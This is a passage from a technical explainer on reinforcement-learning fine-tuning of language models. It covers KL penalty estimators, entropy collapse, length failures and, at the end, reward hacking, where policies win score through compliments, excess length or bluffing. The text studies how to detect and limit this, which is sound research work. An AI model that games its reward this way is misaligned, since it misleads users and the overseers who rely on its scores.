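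Tang and Munos first tested these gradients on a small problem with 100 possible answers. With $k_1$ as a loss and no reward, the divergence rose because zero-mean noise moved the policy at random. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with an answer checker. At $\beta = 0.001$, the correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss gave similar rewards for a given divergence, probably because the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference model. With $k_1$ in the loss, the policy diverged the most for the same reward. They also trained the eight-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it. The smaller model made little progress with $k_3$ in the loss and did better with the correct gradient.

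*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared all four combinations of estimator ($k_1$ or $k_3$) and placement (in the reward or in the loss) on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using checked mathematics answers and four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. With $k_3$ in the reward, runs collapsed partly or completely at every value. With $k_1$ in the loss, some runs were unstable. The other two combinations trained stably, and $k_1$ in the reward gave better final models than $k_3$ in the loss. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task. For Llama, the improvement was larger on mathematics.

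The gradient formulas don't depend on where the reward comes from, so the warning about $k_3$ in the reward should carry over to RLHF. The size of the advantage may differ there. Shah and colleagues could not explain it with their later measurements of entropy and divergence.

A third estimator, $k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log\frac{p}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big)^2$, has a biased value, but it gives the correct gradient for a single token choice when used as a loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a hybrid that takes its value from $k_3$ and its gradient from $k_2$. All these gradients become biased when the samples come from an older policy. Applying a separate loss to each token also ignores how early tokens in a response affect the divergence of later ones. Tang and Munos found that including this effect reduced the divergence faster in the imitation task.

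### Choosing and adapting β

The Gaussian formulas give $\beta = s/\sqrt{2K}$ as a starting value for an optimum with a divergence of $K$ nats. If $s = 1$, $\beta$ is 0.5 for a target of 2 nats and 0.22 for a target of 10. TRL's default of 0.05 would put the optimum at 200 nats, far outside the range where the formula or the reward model should be trusted. A run at this setting normally ends long before it reaches its optimum, so the number of updates and the learning rate limit its drift as much as $\beta$ does. Gao and colleagues similarly found that, in their runs, a stronger penalty affected the true reward much as stopping earlier would have.

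If the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is too large, mean reward levels off early. With a reward of 1 or 0, the optimal policy's odds of success are $e^{1/\beta}$ times the reference model's. At $\beta = 1$, a success rate of 50% can rise only to 73%, and a rate of 1% only to 2.7%. In Shah and colleagues' mathematics runs, higher $\beta$ gave lower accuracy, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty did best.

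That last result doesn't justify removing the penalty from RLHF, where the learned score becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference model. The penalty can be useful even when a checker provides the reward. When Shah and colleagues let the sampling policy lag behind the training policy by 5 to 20 updates, training without a penalty became unstable, while $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss kept it stable.

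An adaptive $\beta$, which the code adjusts to reach a target divergence, is useful when the reward model's scale is unknown, but it can make a faulty penalty worse. If top-k sampling makes the divergence estimate too low, the code lowers $\beta$ even though the policy is drifting. If the code uses $k_1$ as a loss, raising $\beta$ only adds noise. A fixed $\beta$ avoids both problems and keeps the penalised reward curve comparable over time. None of these studies compares the two approaches directly.

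Practitioners have to decide how much divergence from the reference model is acceptable. Hugging Face suggests keeping it between 0 and 10, but gives no evidence for that range. Because divergence is summed over tokens, 10 nats is a large change for a 20-token reply but a small one for a 2,000-token solution.

The amount of preference data matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which $M$ comparisons can support a true gain of at most

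$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

where $q$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and $q = 0.01$, the best attainable true reward stops growing at 7.6 nats. In their experiments, the peak true reward did grow very slowly with the amount of data, up to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Because PPO uses its divergence less efficiently, 7.6 nats would not be a sensible limit for a PPO log.

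### Refreshing the reference model

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. The logged divergence drops to zero and the penalised reward jumps up by the size of the old penalty, although the responses are the same. The policy can then move further at the same $\beta$. If it reached the optimum in each of $m$ rounds, the result would be

$$\pi_m(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{m\,r(y)/\beta}$$

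which is the optimum for the original reference model with $\beta$ divided by $m$. In the Gaussian case, the divergence from the original model grows with $m^2$. Four rounds of 2 nats each leave the policy 32 nats away, while the log never shows more than 2. Developers who refresh the reference should therefore keep the original model and plot the divergence from it as a second curve.

Refreshing the reference model can help, as it did in Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation runs. But if the policy has already started to produce bad responses, a refresh can make the damage permanent, because the penalty will then keep the policy close to those responses. An independent quality check should come before each refresh.

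### When the starting model was poor

A run is hardest to judge when its divergence is very large but its responses are getting better. Suppose the supervised model meets each of three independent requirements, such as the right language, the right format and a complete answer, only once in 1,000 responses. A policy that always meets all three must have a divergence of at least 20.7 nats, even if training changes nothing else about the responses, so a reading of 30 nats would be unremarkable.

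Lambert notes that a very large divergence is worth investigating because it can point to a bug or a broken model. But raising $\beta$ straight away would pull this policy back towards a model that rarely answers properly. A rising score doesn't show that the responses have improved, since it also rose in the two summarisation runs that ended in unreadable text. To check, people or an independent judge have to compare responses from several checkpoints on the same prompts, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them.

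If the later checkpoints give better answers, the reference model needs changing. Developers can fine-tune it on a few hundred good answers and restart, or adopt the best checkpoint as the new reference. If quality stopped improving at 12 nats but the divergence kept rising to 30, they can return to the checkpoint at 12 nats and continue with a higher $\beta$ or a lower learning rate.

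## Repetitive, narrow, overlong and truncated outputs

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, but not whether its answers still vary. If the reference model divides its probability equally among eight good answers and the policy always gives the same one, the divergence is only $\log 8$, or 2.1 nats. At $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty for this is about 0.1 points.

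Four conditions often appear together in failing runs, but each needs its own measurement:

| Condition | Meaning | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | The policy is nearly certain of each next token | Mean entropy per token |
| Narrow outputs | Many responses to one prompt contain few distinct answers | Distinct answers per prompt |
| Repetition | The same phrases recur within one response | Share of repeated four-word sequences |
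| Length failure | Responses hit the length limit, or end before the reasoning is complete | Length distribution and share of truncated responses |

For next-token probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a choice with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has 0.06. Training logs average this over all tokens, so the logged value can be low even when responses vary a lot. A 200-token response with ten even two-way choices and 190 certain tokens averages only 0.035 nats per token, yet it has 1,024 possible versions. Those few uncertain tokens may matter most. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that words that connect reasoning steps, such as "because" and "however", consistently have higher entropy.

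Outputs can also be narrow when entropy is high. A policy might word its film recommendations in hundreds of ways but always recommend the same film. Repetition is a separate problem from narrowness, because each response can repeat a different sentence.

### How entropy falls

Reinforcing a token doesn't always lower entropy. With two possible tokens, where one has probability $p$ and the logit gap is $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$,

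$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -p(1-p)\,z$$

At $p = 0.8$ this is −0.22, so raising the token's probability lowers the entropy. At $p = 0.2$ it is +0.22, so raising the probability increases the entropy until $p$ reaches 0.5.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the general rule for a policy with a separate logit for every token in every context. After a small policy-gradient step of size $\eta$, the entropy in a given context changes by

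$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a \mid s),\ \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the tokens that the policy already favours also have the highest advantages, as expected of a model that is usually right when confident. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and closely tracked the rate at which entropy fell. A few tokens dominate the effect. In the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

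As likely tokens gain probability, the responses to each prompt become more alike, so the reward variance shrinks and the policy learns less. Suppose the policy's usual method always fails on a problem, but a rarer method solves it. If the policy uses the rarer method in 5% of its responses, 34% of groups of eight responses contain a success. If training on other problems has cut the 5% to 0.5%, only 4% of groups do. In the remaining groups, every response fails and gets the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them.

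Training choices affect how quickly this happens. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics. Entropy fell faster with more updates per batch and ended lower with less varied training problems. Extra updates raised the training reward, but they improved mean test accuracy by less than one point and reduced the share of test problems the policy solved at least once in 64 attempts.

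### Entropy and the reward ceiling

Cui and colleagues found a simple relation between the mean entropy $H$ and the validation accuracy $R$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, accuracy is 0.34 at an entropy of 0.6 nats and 0.48 at 0.1 nats. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches its ceiling of $b - a = 0.5$, and further training brings no improvement.

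They fitted the relation to mathematics and code runs of 11 base models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The runs used verifiable rewards, with no KL penalty and no entropy bonus (a term in the objective that rewards randomness). On average, 76% of the improvement and 73% of the entropy loss came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. For the Qwen2.5 family, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9% on mathematics and 1.2% on code.

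A good fit doesn't prove that entropy limits accuracy. In these runs entropy fell and accuracy rose throughout, so a smooth curve could link them even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other training setups have produced different entropy patterns and do not claim the relation is universal.

Jin and colleagues tested whether accuracy can rise without a loss of entropy. They added an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level, and strengthened it for as long as entropy stayed low. Entropy dipped at first, then returned to about its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. The fitted curve describes runs without such entropy control, and this result shows that its ceiling isn't a limit on what the model can learn.

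Jin and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between entropy and mean accuracy, which would be −1 if accuracy always rose as entropy fell. The training data contained only mathematics, yet the correlation was 0.42 on AIME 2024 and 0.09 on MATH500, both mathematics benchmarks, and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Entropy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), runs with a GRPO variant called GTPO lost almost all their entropy early but still scored 61% on MATH500 with a three-billion-parameter model and 71% with a seven-billion-parameter one.

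The constants are unlikely to carry over to RLHF, because a KL penalty can slow the fall in entropy and a learned reward model's score can keep rising after true quality stops improving. The covariance rule should still apply, since it doesn't depend on where the advantages come from.

### How clipping holds back rare tokens

PPO's clip limits relative changes in probability, which holds back rare tokens more than common ones. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 and a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient when it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never affects it. Updates to other tokens can still change the rare token's probability after it reaches 0.012.

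*DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.2, a change known as Clip-Higher. The rare token's probability can then reach 0.0128 in one batch, and the difference compounds over successive batches. If the token gained the maximum in every batch, it would need 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 with an upper limit of 0.2 and 16 with 0.28. In practice it takes longer, because the policy has to sample the token before training can reinforce it.

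Yu and colleagues report that Clip-Higher prevented entropy collapse, but their AIME 2024 result is for the full *DAPO* system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Clip-Higher. Cui and colleagues tested Clip-Higher separately and compared it with two methods of their own that act on tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov removes a small random selection of these tokens from the gradient. KL-Cov applies a penalty when the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance move away from their values at sampling. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5 models, and the averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks.

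| Method | 7B average | 32B average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

Clip-Higher made almost no difference to the smaller model's average. It helped the larger model on the hardest problems but hurt it on easier ones. Cui and colleagues made eight updates per batch, so clipping could take effect many times. With only one update per batch, the probability ratio is always 1, so neither clipping limit has any effect.

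The lower limit has the opposite effect, because it stops training from further reducing the probability of a token with a negative advantage. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, under simplifying conditions, that the upper clip reduces entropy and the lower clip increases it even when the rewards are random. A policy can therefore lose entropy without learning anything useful. Experiments by Jin and colleagues fit this result. Entropy collapsed most severely when they loosened the lower limit to 0.28 and stayed higher than normal when they tightened it to 0.12.

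### When entropy rises too far

Attempts to prevent low entropy can raise entropy until the text becomes incoherent. Long responses are especially vulnerable. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, 39% of 500-token responses contain at least one nonsense token. At 1%, more than 99% do. Each nonsense token also becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow.

An entropy bonus can make this failure self-sustaining. Once nearly all responses are too garbled to earn any reward, the rewards no longer differ and the reward gradient vanishes. The bonus still has a gradient, so training keeps making the policy more random. Cui and colleagues tried four fixed bonus strengths. The bonus had little effect at 0.0001 and 0.001, and entropy exploded at 0.01. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than with other baselines.

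Clip-Higher carries a similar risk. Jin and colleagues found that it made entropy rise during training, and rise faster with more updates per batch. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, Clip-Higher improved accuracy early on, but training gradually became unstable and accuracy then declined.

Verma built successive versions of a search agent and saw entropy collapse in the first and explode in the next two. Clip-Higher alone did not solve the problem in the fourth version. In the fifth, which used Clip-Cov, the entropy swings gradually died down. These were single runs on a small budget, so they don't show that Clip-Cov works in general. When entropy first collapses and then explodes, Verma recommends checking entropy, the standard deviation of rewards and response length.

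### Losing equally good answers

Many prompts have several good answers, and a policy may drop most of them even if the reward model scores them equally. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising expected reward causes this loss by itself. They consider a policy with a separate logit for each possible outcome and follow the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The ratio between the probabilities of outcomes $i$ and $j$ then changes as

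$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

If both outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more likely one gains probability faster. Suppose two good answers earn 1 and start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, while bad answers earn 0 and have the remaining 0.7. Solving these equations gives the two good answers probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.07 when the mean reward reaches 0.99. Their ratio has grown from 2 to 14, although their rewards are equal.

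The example depends on there being bad answers, because if all possible answers earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities wouldn't change. It also depends on how training updates the policy. The idealised update described earlier multiplies each response's probability by $1 + \eta A(y)$, so the probabilities of two equally good answers grow by the same factor and keep their ratio of 2. Both this update and the one in the example increase expected reward, so the objective alone can't cause the ratio between equally rewarded answers to change.

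Sinha and colleagues also state that entropy bonuses and KL penalties don't affect the equation as long as the objective remains expected reward. But adding either term to the objective means it is no longer expected reward alone. With a KL penalty, the optimum $\pi^*$ given earlier keeps equally good answers in the same proportions as the reference model. A real run may still narrow before reaching that optimum, because it uses finite samples and shared weights.

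Their first experiment used a small grid with four equally rewarding regions. GRPO, trained with an entropy bonus, concentrated on one region. Their method, which divides each reward by its outcome's frequency in the group, recovered all four. On a four-dimensional grid, its advantage over GRPO was much smaller.

The method gives up some mean reward to gain variety. At equilibrium, each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so two outcomes worth 1 and 0.5 get probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The mean reward levels off at 0.83, although always choosing the better outcome would earn 1. Learned scores have an arbitrary zero point, which affects these probabilities. Adding ten to both rewards would change the split to 51% and 49%. The code also has to determine whether two responses count as the same outcome, which is easy for positions on a grid but hard for essays.

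*Escaping Policy Contraction* (ICLR 2026) measures the loss of variety in RLHF with a support retention ratio, the share of the supervised model's responses that still have a non-negligible probability under the trained policy. The paper's variant of PPO optimises reward, entropy and KL divergence together and aims for a target entropy. Across three preference datasets and four models, it raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 and the win rate by 2 to 4 points compared with PPO. This suggests that retaining variety need not reduce quality, but the method changes too much at once to show that variety caused the improvement.

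The cut-off for "non-negligible" has to allow for response length, because making each token in a 200-token response 10% less likely makes the whole response more than a billion times less likely. The ratio can also fall because the policy has improved and stopped writing the supervised model's bad responses. Calculating the ratio only for responses that people rated highly would avoid this ambiguity.

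### Repetition and overlong responses

Low entropy can turn an occasional repetition into one that continues until the output reaches its length limit. Suppose the policy has started to repeat a 20-token sentence. If it has a 5% chance of moving on after each repetition, it writes the sentence about 20 times on average, or 400 tokens. If that chance falls to 0.5%, the average rises to 200 times, or 4,000 tokens, which is enough to reach many length limits. Some reward models also give repetitive text high scores, so training reinforces it.

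Longer responses may contain useful reasoning, so response length alone isn't enough to identify repetition. In Cui and colleagues' runs with Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, responses grew longer while accuracy improved. Reading the longest responses, or counting repeated word sequences in them, shows whether the extra tokens contribute anything.

The way GRPO averages the loss can also lengthen responses. If the code first averages over the tokens in each response, a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token when it has 100 tokens but only −0.001 when it has 1,000. GRPO then penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Verma credits the work on a variant called Dr. GRPO with finding and removing this bias.

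Growing response length leads to a sudden collapse when responses no longer finish within the token limit. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one seven-billion-parameter run trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. The responses had grown to the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box had fallen from 95.2% to 1.0%. Since nearly every response failed, most groups had no reward variance. Clip-Cov also selected no tokens in most of these updates, so the run had little signal to recover from.

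When an answer checker assigns the reward, truncation can lower the score of a policy that could have answered correctly. Developers can test for this by letting the policy continue some truncated responses under a higher length limit. If it then reaches correct answers, the limit caused at least part of the drop in reward. If it keeps repeating itself, a higher limit would only waste compute. In RLHF, truncation can lower or raise the mean reward, depending on the fixed score given to unfinished responses.

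### Responses too short to solve the problem

Length penalties can cause the opposite problem. The table shows this happening in the runs from *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* described earlier, which all had a bonus for short correct answers. Before training, the model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and used an average of 5,553 tokens.

| Weight of length penalty on wrong answers | Accuracy at step 400 | Accuracy at step 1,200 | Tokens at step 1,200 |
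|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6% | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8% | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8% | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8% | 66.2% | 1,453 |

At step 400, all five runs seemed successful, with shorter responses and almost the same accuracy. By step 1,200, all but the first had collapsed.

GRPO's normalisation could explain why a weight of 0.01 was enough. When all 16 answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only in the length term. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so 0.01 produces the same advantages as 0.3. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9, so the paper is wrong to say that advantages can grow without limit as the lengths become more similar.

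A bonus for short correct answers has the same effect in groups where every answer is correct, which are common on easy problems. The shortest answers in these groups get large positive advantages only because they are short. This may explain why the second run without a penalty collapsed.

The evidence doesn't isolate the penalty on wrong answers as the cause. For the three weights above zero in the table, the printed formula gives a wrong answer a reward of $-\beta(1 - \ell/L)$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the length penalty, $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $L$ is the limit. This reward is higher for longer wrong answers, which is the opposite of what the paper describes. Another method in the comparison, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, yet it also collapsed, to 55.8%. All these methods favour short correct answers, which may have caused much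 of the damage.

The paper's proposed remedy rewards brevity only in correct answers, measures length against a recent average, and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. It reached 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, but accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Length limits and bonuses therefore need monitoring by problem difficulty, because results on easy problems can hide the loss of longer reasoning. One of the two simpler runs without a penalty also stayed stable, so a single successful run can't establish that the remedy is reliable.

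### When low entropy is a success

On a task with one right answer, a policy that has learned the answer should have low entropy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses the negative of a response's average token entropy as the only reward, without checking the answer, and reports better reasoning.

For example, suppose a policy answers 70 problems correctly 60% of the time and another 30 problems correctly 30% of the time, and gives the same wrong answer to each problem the rest of the time. Its mean accuracy is 51%. If it starts always giving its most common answer to each problem, it will solve the first 70 every time and never solve the other 30. Mean accuracy rises to 70%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in eight attempts falls from 98% to 70%. Further training on the same problems would then achieve nothing, because all the answers in each group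 would be the same.

A policy's confidence doesn't show which of its answers are right. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. The useful measurements are mean accuracy on held-out problems and the share of those problems that the policy solves at least once in many attempts, both compared with the initial policy. If mean accuracy is close to what is attainable, low entropy reflects successful training. If mean accuracy has stalled well below that level and the policy no longer solves problems it used to solve occasionally, the policy has lost answers it needed for further learning.

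The two measurements can favour different policies. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, DAPO had the highest MATH500 accuracy among the seven-billion-parameter models, 77.2%, when each model chose its most likely token at every step. But it solved 92.6% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, while two other methods solved 94.8% and 94.0%. Single-answer accuracy matters more for a policy that will give users one answer, and the 64-attempt figure matters more for one that will continue training. Neither figure is available for open-ended requests such as stories, so developers need to count distinct responses and ask people or an independent judge to rate their quality.

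## Reward hacking: rising scores and falling quality

Reward hacking means gaining score through features that do not improve true quality. It can start well before overoptimisation, the stage of training in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Suppose training makes answers more accurate, which adds 1.0 to their true quality, but also adds compliments, which raise the score and lower true quality by 0.1. The policy is already reward hacking, even though true quality has risen by 0.9. If accuracy then stops improving but the policy keeps adding compliments, true quality starts to fall and overoptimisation begins.

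### Why high scores select for errors

A response's score $r$ is its true quality $v$ plus the reward model's error $e$. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the expected quality of a response with score $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid r] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}\; r$$

If quality and error have equal variances, a response that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5. The errors average zero over all responses, but their average is positive over the high-scoring ones that training reinforces.

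This effect makes quality rise more slowly than the score, but it can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to errors that grow as the policy leaves the range of the comparison data. If longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after answers become too long.

Zheng and colleagues read the test pairs on which their reward models disagreed most with people, and found errors that a policy could exploit. The Chinese model gave higher scores to much longer responses, some of which contained invented facts. The English model gave low scores to responses that admitted a lack of information, so a policy trained on its scores would learn to bluff. Given a request for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish, the English model scored an inaccurate description above a response that asked for more details.

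Reward-model errors can limit quality even if they average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes large errors only on responses within one standard deviation of the mean. The highest scores then go almost entirely to these middling responses, because errors can raise a score more than real differences in quality can. Kwa and colleagues give the expected quality of the highest-scoring responses as zero. It should be one, because the best of the middling responses need the smallest error to reach a given score, but quality still stops rising at that level.

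### The gold-model experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead and treated its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-$n$ sampling, and tracked the gold score.

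The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score, $a$ describes the early improvement, and $b$ describes how quickly the losses grow. The values of $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

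Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$. Setting the derivative $a - b - b\log d$ to zero gives $\log d = 1.5$, so quality peaks at a divergence of $d^2 = e^3$, or about 20 nats. Quality returns to its starting level when $\log d = a/b = 2.5$, at a divergence of $d^2 = e^5$, or about 148 nats. The score grew roughly in proportion to $d$ in the experiments, so the table uses $d$ as the score.

| KL divergence (nats) | Score | True quality |
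|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

In this example, stopping anywhere between 5 and 50 nats loses little quality. But the best stopping point is very sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106, so a limit that worked for one reward model may be far too high or too low for another.

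Under reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$, so quality peaked later and higher. More data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons, but below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training for four passes over the same comparisons did not raise it. A 6-billion-parameter policy started at a higher quality than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

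In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with openly available models. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia policy to summarise Reddit posts with Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's normalisation terms. The gold score peaked near 100 nats and then collapsed while the training score kept rising. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses fell towards 50%, which is chance. Unlike the earlier studies, they found that beyond about a million comparisons, the reward model overfitted and the policies got worse.

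Both studies used a gold model to judge quality. This model may share errors with the reward models that learn from it, and the experiments would then understate hacking. They also can't reveal cases where human labellers choose a response that only looks good.

### Pattern collapse

The usual training curves can look healthy while quality falls. When Zheng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Chinese model with a plain version of PPO, the loss converged and the reward score rose, but people and GPT-4 did not judge the higher-scoring policies to be better. The policy had settled on a few patterns that the reward model scored too highly, a failure the researchers call pattern collapse. Its responses grew longer, its divergence from the supervised model increased, and its perplexity fell.

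Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A policy that gives each token it writes a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and at 0.8 the perplexity is 1.25. Falling perplexity means that the policy is assigning higher probability to the tokens it writes. Zheng and colleagues consider perplexity, length and KL divergence more informative about stability than the score or the loss. These measures should be compared with those from a successful run, because length and perplexity changed in the same way early in all their runs, including the stable ones. The distribution of scores also developed a long tail, which a plot of the mean would not show.

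The researchers then tested ways of restraining the policy. Training converged with all of them, but it stayed stable for long only with a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. The entropy bonus was very sensitive to its settings and had no clear advantage, so they recommend the KL penalty. They also tried computing PPO's probability ratio against the reference model instead of the policy that wrote the samples. Combined with a KL penalty, this made training even more stable but lowered final performance.

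The final recipe, PPO-max, combines a KL penalty with reward normalisation and clipping, a pretrained critic and several smaller changes. It trained stably for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, people preferred its responses in 62% of comparisons and the supervised model's in 5%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. These comparisons show that the whole recipe improved the responses, but not how much each part contributed. PPO also lowered scores on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, a drop that the reward model did not measure. Mixing pretraining text into the updates made the drop smaller.

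### Whether a KL penalty prevents hacking

The argument that a KL penalty prevents hacking has four premises:

1. The reward model is accurate on responses like those in its comparison data.
2. The reference model writes responses of that kind.
3. If the policy has a low KL divergence from the reference model, the reward model is accurate on the policy's responses too.
4. The penalty keeps the divergence low.

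If all four hold, a policy that gains score under the penalty also gains quality.

The penalty keeps the divergence low enough only if $\beta$ is large enough. In the example above, the score is $d$ and the penalty is $\beta d^2$, so the penalised reward peaks at $d = 1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.11$, the divergence $d^2$ at that point is about 21 nats, close to the peak in quality. With $\beta = 0.05$, it is 100 nats, where more than half of the gain in quality has been lost. Developers can't calculate the right $\beta$ in advance, because it depends on where quality peaks.

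This calculation assumes that the penalty changes only where training ends. The early-stopping result from Gao and colleagues supports this assumption, because the gold score at a given divergence was the same whatever $\beta$ was used in training. However, the penalty raised the training score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

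Other results suggest that the penalty can do more than early stopping. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 policy to follow instructions and used early stopping in every run, with or without the penalty. The policies trained with the penalty still won more comparisons at all three sizes, and the largest won 52.8% with it and 44.2% without it. Most of these figures come from one run each.

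Kwa and colleagues dispute that a low divergence keeps the reward accurate. Suppose the reference model writes a certain meaningless response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. A policy that writes it once in a thousand times, and is otherwise unchanged, has a divergence of only 0.006 nats. Its mean score rises by 10 points, though 999 of every 1,000 responses are the same as before. If the errors were normally distributed, a one-in-a-million error would be less than five standard deviations, so the same change would raise the mean score by only 0.005 standard deviations. The earlier result on heavy-tailed rewards generalises this example. Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

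One reply is that training is unlikely to find such a policy. PPO can reinforce only responses it samples, and with 512 responses per batch, a one-in-a-million response would appear about once in 2,000 batches. Kwa and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and their theorem shows only that these policies exist. In practice, hacks are more likely to grow from common features such as response length, which the policy can increase gradually.

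Another reply is that the rewards in Kwa and colleagues' tests looked light-tailed, but light tails alone do not guarantee against hacking. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall instead, so at least one of these conditions must have failed in their experiment. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely depended on quality. The responses that a reward model overrates most may be ones that people particularly dislike, such as long answers full of invented facts.

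The evidence suggests that a suitable KL penalty delays reward hacking and often leads to a better policy, but not that it prevents hacking. Setting the penalty's strength requires checking quality independently of the reward score.

### When hacking makes the logged reward fall or stall

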